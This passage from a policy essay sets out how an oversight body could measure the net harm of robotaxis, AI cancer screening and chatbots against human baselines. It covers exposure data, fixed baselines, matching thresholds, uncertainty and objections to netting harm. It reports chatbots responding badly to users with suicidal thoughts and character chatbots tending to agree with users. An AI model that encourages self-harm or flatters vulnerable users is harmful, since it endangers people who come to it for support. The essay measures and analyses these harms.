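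Next, the body should require companies to report exposure. Without such a rule, researchers have to work with whatever companies publish. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), for example, estimated Waymo's mileage for the period it studied by interpolating between the company's published totals. *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (2023) observes that researchers without independent data have to rely on crash rates that manufacturers choose to publish.

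If a fleet drives mostly downtown, the oversight body needs its yearly mileage by district, rather than as a single total, so that it can apply the human crash rate for each district. Mileage by time of day and type of road would help in the same way.

The reporting duty should also last as long as the oversight body keeps its account. The United States stopped updating its public data on Covid vaccinations on 11 May 2023, while regulators kept asking companies for new analyses. According to Serradell and colleagues, some companies ended their analyses at the last update, which left out newer cases. Others estimated doses from distribution figures or insurance claims, which made the results hard to interpret.

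### Fixing the baseline before the results arrive

Anyone who chooses the human baseline after seeing the results can pick one that produces the verdict they want. The body should therefore publish its baseline, and its reasons for choosing it, before each reporting period begins. In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose an "evaluation contract" that sets out such assumptions before anyone interprets the data. It covers the outcome, the exposure, the operating conditions, how the data were produced and the comparison group. They argue for the contract on methodological grounds and do not test it.

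Vaccine research shows how much a baseline can vary. In the figures that Black and colleagues collected, nerve disorders of the Guillain-Barré type were more than twice as common among men over 65 in Finland as in the UK. An expected number of cases based on Finnish men could therefore hide a doubling among British men. During the pandemic, companies and regulators chose different background rates and risk windows, which made their results hard to compare. One body should set the baseline for all companies doing the same kind of work.

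An oversight body could publish a main baseline, such as all drivers on the same streets, and one or two alternatives, such as sober drivers. If the human crash rate changes, the body can update the baseline on a set date and show the results under both versions. Sawant and Stensrud's circle of tuberculosis treatments shows why the comparison should stay fixed between updates.

### Using the same threshold on both sides

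The IIHS comparison showed that counting minor bumps for robotaxis but only police-recorded crashes for people can reverse the result. Even a threshold that seems objective can mislead. Police databases often treat a crash as serious if a vehicle needed towing, but robotaxi operators send a tow truck whenever a vehicle cannot resume driving itself, even if it is barely damaged. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle was towed, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle was.

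When any tow made a crash count as serious, backing crashes made up ten times as large a share of serious crashes for driverless cars as for human drivers. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no backing crashes qualified as serious. A tow is therefore a poor threshold unless the oversight body knows why the vehicle was towed.

Companies may also fill in the same form differently. When no one is on board, Waymo enters "none" as the type of driver, while Cruise entered "remote". An analyst who treats only "none" as driverless finds 455 Waymo crashes from 2021 to 2024 and one from all other companies combined.

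Empty cars complicate injury counts because they have no occupants to injure. Among the more serious driverless crashes, 28 per cent injured someone, compared with 66 per cent of comparable human crashes. With passengers in the driverless car, the figure was 44 per cent, so empty cars account for about 42 per cent of the gap. A body that wants to know how dangerous the driving is should report injuries to people outside the car separately, since these can happen whether or not the car is empty.

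Teoh and colleagues say that reading every crash narrative by hand will become unsustainable as fleets grow. Jang instead used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to apply written rules. It classified about 27 per cent of a comparable set of crashes as definitely or possibly reportable to the police, compared with 22 per cent for the IIHS researchers. But when Jang made changes that should not matter under the rules, such as renaming the operator, the model's classification changed in about 18 per cent of tests. An oversight body could use a model for the first reading and have people check a random sample, including crashes the model ruled out.

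### Calculating the result

Suppose a city's robotaxis drive 20 million miles in a year and have 24 crashes that injure someone. The published human baseline is two such crashes per million miles, so the oversight body would expect 40 from human drivers over the same distance. The table divides these invented crashes by who was hurt, assuming no crash hurt people in both groups.

| Who was hurt | Expected | Observed | Ratio | 95% interval | Net harm |
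|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone | 40 | 24 | 0.60 | 0.38 to 0.89 | −16 |
| People in vehicles | 30 | 9 | 0.30 | 0.14 to 0.57 | −21 |
| Pedestrians and cyclists | 10 | 15 | 1.50 | 0.84 to 2.47 | +5 |

The fleet has fewer injury crashes than people would have had, and luck alone is unlikely to explain the difference. But the intervals allow only for luck in the observed count. If the human baseline could be anywhere from 1.5 to 2.5 crashes per million miles, the expected number of crashes is between 30 and 50. Combining the extremes of both ranges gives a ratio between 0.31 and 1.19, so the body can no longer rule out that the robotaxis are worse. It should publish this wider range too.

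The overall figures may hide worse outcomes for pedestrians and cyclists than before, just as the overall myocarditis figures hid a risk to young men. The interval includes 1, so one year of data is not enough to tell. If the next year's numbers were the same, the combined interval would run from 1.01 to 2.14, and chance would be an unlikely explanation. The body can ask the company how its cars detect people on foot before then.

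Splitting the results into too many groups creates false alarms. Black and colleagues cite a calculation that 55 per cent of California's census tracts will, by chance, appear to have a raised rate of at least one type of cancer. The body should therefore choose the groups in advance and treat a high ratio in one of them as a reason to investigate.

### Reviewing successes as well as failures

The totals show whether harm has fallen, but not how often the AI helped or misled someone. Ordinary reviews cannot show this either, because they focus on bad outcomes. An oversight body can correct for this by also reviewing a random sample of successes.

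In Lehner and Yeo's screening example, clinicians using AI find 1,600 cancers among 10,000 patients and miss 400. Suppose reviewers examine all 400 missed cancers and a random 160 of the 1,600 found. If their reviews are accurate, they will identify 100 cancers missed because of the AI and about 25 found because of it. Since the sample covers a tenth of the cancers found, they would estimate that about 250 were found because of the AI.

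To set a human baseline for finding tumours, an oversight body could have other clinicians read the same scans without AI, with scans of healthy patients mixed in. These clinicians must not know the diagnosis, because hindsight would make the tumours seem easier to find. Their readings won't show what the original clinician would have decided, but they can show what clinicians of similar skill usually decide. For a chatbot, the sample should include conversations that no one complained about.

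### Listing new kinds of failure separately

Some AI failures have no useful human baseline. Vaccine makers had the same problem with multisystem inflammatory syndrome, a newly described condition that can follow Covid infection. At a regulator's request, one company widened its search to include related terms such as sepsis. The syndrome affects an estimated 0.5 to 2 children per 100,000 a year after infection, while sepsis affects 300 to 600 adults per 100,000, so the combined comparison was impossible to interpret.

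If a robotaxi drags a pedestrian, the oversight body should count the injury in its total. It should also describe the failure in a separate list, with its suspected cause, the number of vehicles that share it, and whether the company has fixed it. Otherwise one dragging would go unnoticed among dozens of ordinary crashes. The list doesn't have to include a rate, because its purpose is to prompt an investigation.

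### Saying when the data are too thin

An oversight body also needs a rule for when to give no verdict. If a fleet has had no injury crashes, the 95 per cent interval for its true expected count runs up to 3.7. If human drivers would have caused only three over the same distance, a count of zero is not enough to show that the fleet is safer. The body could therefore refuse to call any system safer than people until it has driven far enough that human drivers would be expected to cause more than four injury crashes. It could set a higher minimum if it wants to detect smaller improvements.

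Mengesha and colleagues apply a similar principle when they estimate harm from incomplete sources. They abstain if experts cannot agree or if the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. For example, they looked for a trend in wrongful arrests caused by facial recognition in the United States. They found only a handful of documented cases a year. Federal agencies ran some 60,000 searches over several years, but the researchers found no complete figures for state and local police, who do most of the searching. They classified the trend as unknown, which at least lets lawmakers see what data to demand.

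### Tracking a trend without a human baseline

For many uses of AI, nobody has a human baseline yet. An oversight body can still ask whether the harm per use is rising or falling, and Mengesha and colleagues have designed a method for this that starts by ranking the evidence. Direct measurement by an authoritative source ranks highest, followed by estimates that combine several partial sources, then expert judgment. If none of these works, they abstain.

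They then compare two periods and place the result in one of four categories.

| Category | Exposure | Harm per exposure | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising | Rising | Urgent attention and possibly new rules |
| Mitigating | Rising | Falling | Continued close monitoring |
| Concentrating | Falling | Rising | Protection for those still exposed |
| Receding | Falling | Falling | Continue the present approach |

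A system's category does not measure how much harm it does. A "Mitigating" system can injure more people every year if its use grows faster than its safety improves, and a "Receding" one can still do a lot of harm.

Mengesha and colleagues argue that a trend is more reliable than a single year's estimate, because a bias that stays the same from year to year cancels out. But the bias may have changed in their own analysis of autonomous vehicles. They counted 537 incidents over about 57 million miles in 2024 and 1,021 over about 187 million in 2025, so the rate fell from 9.4 per million miles to 5.4. Their model gave the "Mitigating" category a weight of 91 per cent.

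But NHTSA stopped requiring reports of many minor crashes in June 2025. At the 2024 rate, companies would have reported about 1,760 incidents in 2025, 740 more than they did. Most reported crashes are minor, so the rule change could explain a good part of that difference. An oversight body that changes its reporting rules should collect data under both the old and new rules for a while.

### Four million bad conversations

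In their main case, Mengesha and colleagues examine conversations in which American users seek support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. A conversation counts as a risk event if the chatbot encourages those thoughts or fails to discourage them.

There is no count of these conversations, so Mengesha and colleagues estimated the number from public figures. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15 per cent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied this percentage to the American users of all the main chatbots. They estimated the number of those users from ChatGPT's user figures, its share of web traffic and the proportion of its users in the United States. They then used OpenAI's tests of its models to estimate that 60 per cent of responses were bad until July 2025, 20 per cent in August and September, and 8 per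 cent from October.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Conversations with bad responses | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Bad responses per conversation | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.56 times the 2024 rate |

Someone who counted only the bad responses would conclude that chatbots had become more dangerous, although the rate per conversation fell by 44 per cent. The paper prints the ratio upside down, as 3/1.7 instead of 1.7/3, which is about 0.56 before rounding.

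Both yearly rates follow from the assumed percentages. Mengesha and colleagues calculated the number of bad conversations by multiplying the total number of conversations by the share of bad responses, so dividing bad conversations by total conversations returns that share. An error in OpenAI's figures would therefore change the trend directly, while an error in the number of users would hardly affect it. The yearly average also doesn't show how sudden the improvement was. On these assumptions, the rate stayed the same until August 2025, and by October it was less than a seventh of what it had been.

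The estimate of four million is less certain than the direction of the trend. OpenAI measured the quality of responses in "challenging" conversations, and its models probably did better in ordinary ones, which would make four million too high. But other companies' chatbots may respond worse than ChatGPT, whose share of users fell from around 80 to 60 per cent over the two years. Character-based chatbots are a particular concern because they are popular with teenagers and tend to agree with their users.

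The researchers' model gives "Mitigating" a weight of 58.6 per cent, "Escalating" 9.8 per cent and "Unclassifiable" 31.6 per cent. They assumed that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5, then drew random values within roughly those ranges. The rate of bad responses falls in about 82 per cent of draws and rises in about 14 per cent. The model subtracts the second figure from the first, which leaves about 69 per cent, and splits that between "Mitigating" and "Escalating" in proportion to the two figures. It assigns the rest to "Unclassifiable".

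On the model's own assumptions, the probability that chatbots became safer per conversation would therefore be about 82 per cent, not 58.6 per cent. Even the 82 per cent is uncertain, because the factors of two and 1.5 are rough guesses. The model also treats errors in harm and exposure as unrelated, although the harm estimate was calculated from the exposure estimate.

### What would the user have done instead?

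All of these figures describe gross harm. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that a full analysis must subtract the harm avoided when AI displaces other causes of harm, but they don't estimate a baseline for this case. To do so, they would need to know whether users would otherwise have talked to a friend, seen a clinician, searched the web or told no one.

The choice of baseline could determine whether chatbots look better or worse than the human alternative. Suppose friends respond badly in 40 per cent of such conversations and clinicians in 5 per cent. If all 12 million conversations had been with friends, there would have been 4.8 million bad responses, 0.8 million more than with chatbots. With clinicians there would have been 0.6 million, 3.4 million fewer than with chatbots. These percentages are invented, and the true mix of alternatives is unknown. The surveys that Mengesha and colleagues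 cite show that many Americans use AI for mental health support, but they don't measure what people would have done without it.

Counting bad responses fails as a measure when a user would otherwise have told no one, because without a conversation the number of bad responses is zero. For people who have nowhere else to turn, the count can only show a chatbot doing harm, even if its good responses help them greatly. A search engine raises a similar difficulty, since its results may include both a crisis line and dangerous material.

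A fair comparison would need an outcome that can happen with or without a chatbot, such as emergency treatment for self-harm within the next month. Chatbot companies usually don't know whether that happens, and linking private conversations to medical records would be a serious intrusion. Researchers could instead follow volunteers who agree to share both, though volunteers may differ from other users. Until someone has such data, an oversight body should publish the trend in bad responses and say that net harm is unknown.

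### Objections to netting harm

One objection is that the companies under scrutiny supply the data. Lin and colleagues note that the operator usually has the most complete records and an interest in what they show. Company wording can also influence an outside analysis. Jang had a language model read operators' crash narratives and told it to judge which vehicle struck the other by the contact alone. In 26 crashes, the recorded area of contact showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other one, but the model reached that conclusion in only seven.

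Narratives also omit details. Of 512 crashes for which the operator's form named a police agency, the model classified 237 as not reportable because the narrative never mentioned the police. The body should therefore require raw records, such as video and sensor logs, and check a random sample of them. It should also compare company reports with at least one source the company doesn't control, such as injury claims, police files or hospital records, which could reveal crashes the company left out.

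Another objection is that a good average can hide harm shifted onto other people, as may have happened to the pedestrians and cyclists in the invented city. A rule could require the body to publish the net harm to each group it named in advance, and to limit how far the risk to any group may rise. If a group's risk exceeds the limit, the company would have to reduce it, whatever the total harm. The groups should include people who never chose to use the system. The body should also list deaths, serious injuries and minor injuries separately, because a single score would hide a decision about how many minor injuries equal one death.

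The most serious moral objection is that a company could use prevented harm to excuse avoidable harm. Suppose investigators find that six of the 24 crashes resulted from a fault the company had known about for months. Its lawyers might argue that the fleet had still prevented 16 crashes. But if the company had fixed the fault and nothing else had changed, the fleet would have prevented 22. Preventing other crashes does not help the victims of those six, and the company is still responsible for them, just as a surgeon who saves many lives is still responsible for a patient injured through carelessness.

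An oversight body should use net harm as one factor in deciding whether the fleet may operate or grow. It should use avoidable harm to determine repairs, penalties and compensation, with no deduction for crashes prevented elsewhere. Once a fix exists, the body should compare the fleet with a repaired version of itself as well as with human drivers.

Ignoring net harm altogether would also have a drawback, because organisations such as Lehner and Yeo's clinic would get little credit for using a helpful AI system. If regulators publish the harm a system prevents and consider that harm in licensing, a clinic has less reason to reject the system. Counting prevented harm this way does not change the claim of the patient whose cancer was missed through negligence.

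### Who could run the account

A regulator can compel companies to provide data, but it may be reluctant to publish figures that make its own approvals look bad. An independent research body can calculate more freely but cannot demand records. It is probably most practical for the regulator to collect the data and for a separate body to set the baseline, do the calculations and publish the results.

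Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers share a database of AI incidents and fund an AI research body modelled on the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. They cite the Closed Claims Project, which pooled medical malpractice claims and turned them into safety advice. They say this advice contributed to a sharp fall in deaths. Insurers receive claims from the people harmed and have a financial reason to estimate losses accurately. But their records would miss harms for which few people can claim, such as an unfair refusal of credit, so a consumer or civil rights agency would have to look for those.

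Trout and colleagues also propose that NIST, the US standards institute, collect anonymous voluntary reports, as NASA does for aviation. Staff might admit mistakes they would hide from a regulator, which could reveal new kinds of failure. But nobody would know what share of failures people had reported, so the reports could not be used to calculate a rate of harm. They would suit the separate list of new failures better than the calculation of net harm.

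### What it would cost

No published estimate appears to cover the cost of the whole account. Mengesha and colleagues say that an analyst needs one to two hours to answer one of their monitoring questions, and 35 of the 44 professionals they surveyed said they would have time. But that method uses existing public data and doesn't include a human baseline. For automated driving, monthly mileage reports would add roughly $200,000 a year, as estimated earlier.

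The work can grow quickly, as it did during the pandemic. Serradell and colleagues report that in early 2021 some companies were tracking 45 conditions a month, which took about 300 estimates and filled thousands of pages. By the end of 2023 they were tracking more than 60 conditions with over 600 estimates, and needed dedicated teams of doctors, epidemiologists and programmers. Part of the growth came from repeating each analysis under different assumptions, and regulators had never said when the companies could stop.

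An oversight body could start with a few questions for which a human baseline already exists, such as how many people are injured in robotaxi crashes and how many cancers are missed in screening. It could set an end date for each question and renew only those that had influenced a decision. The largest expense would probably be measuring how well people do the same work, for example by having clinicians read thousands of scans without AI. But every company selling a similar product could use the same baseline, so the body wouldn't have to pay for a new one until human performance changed.
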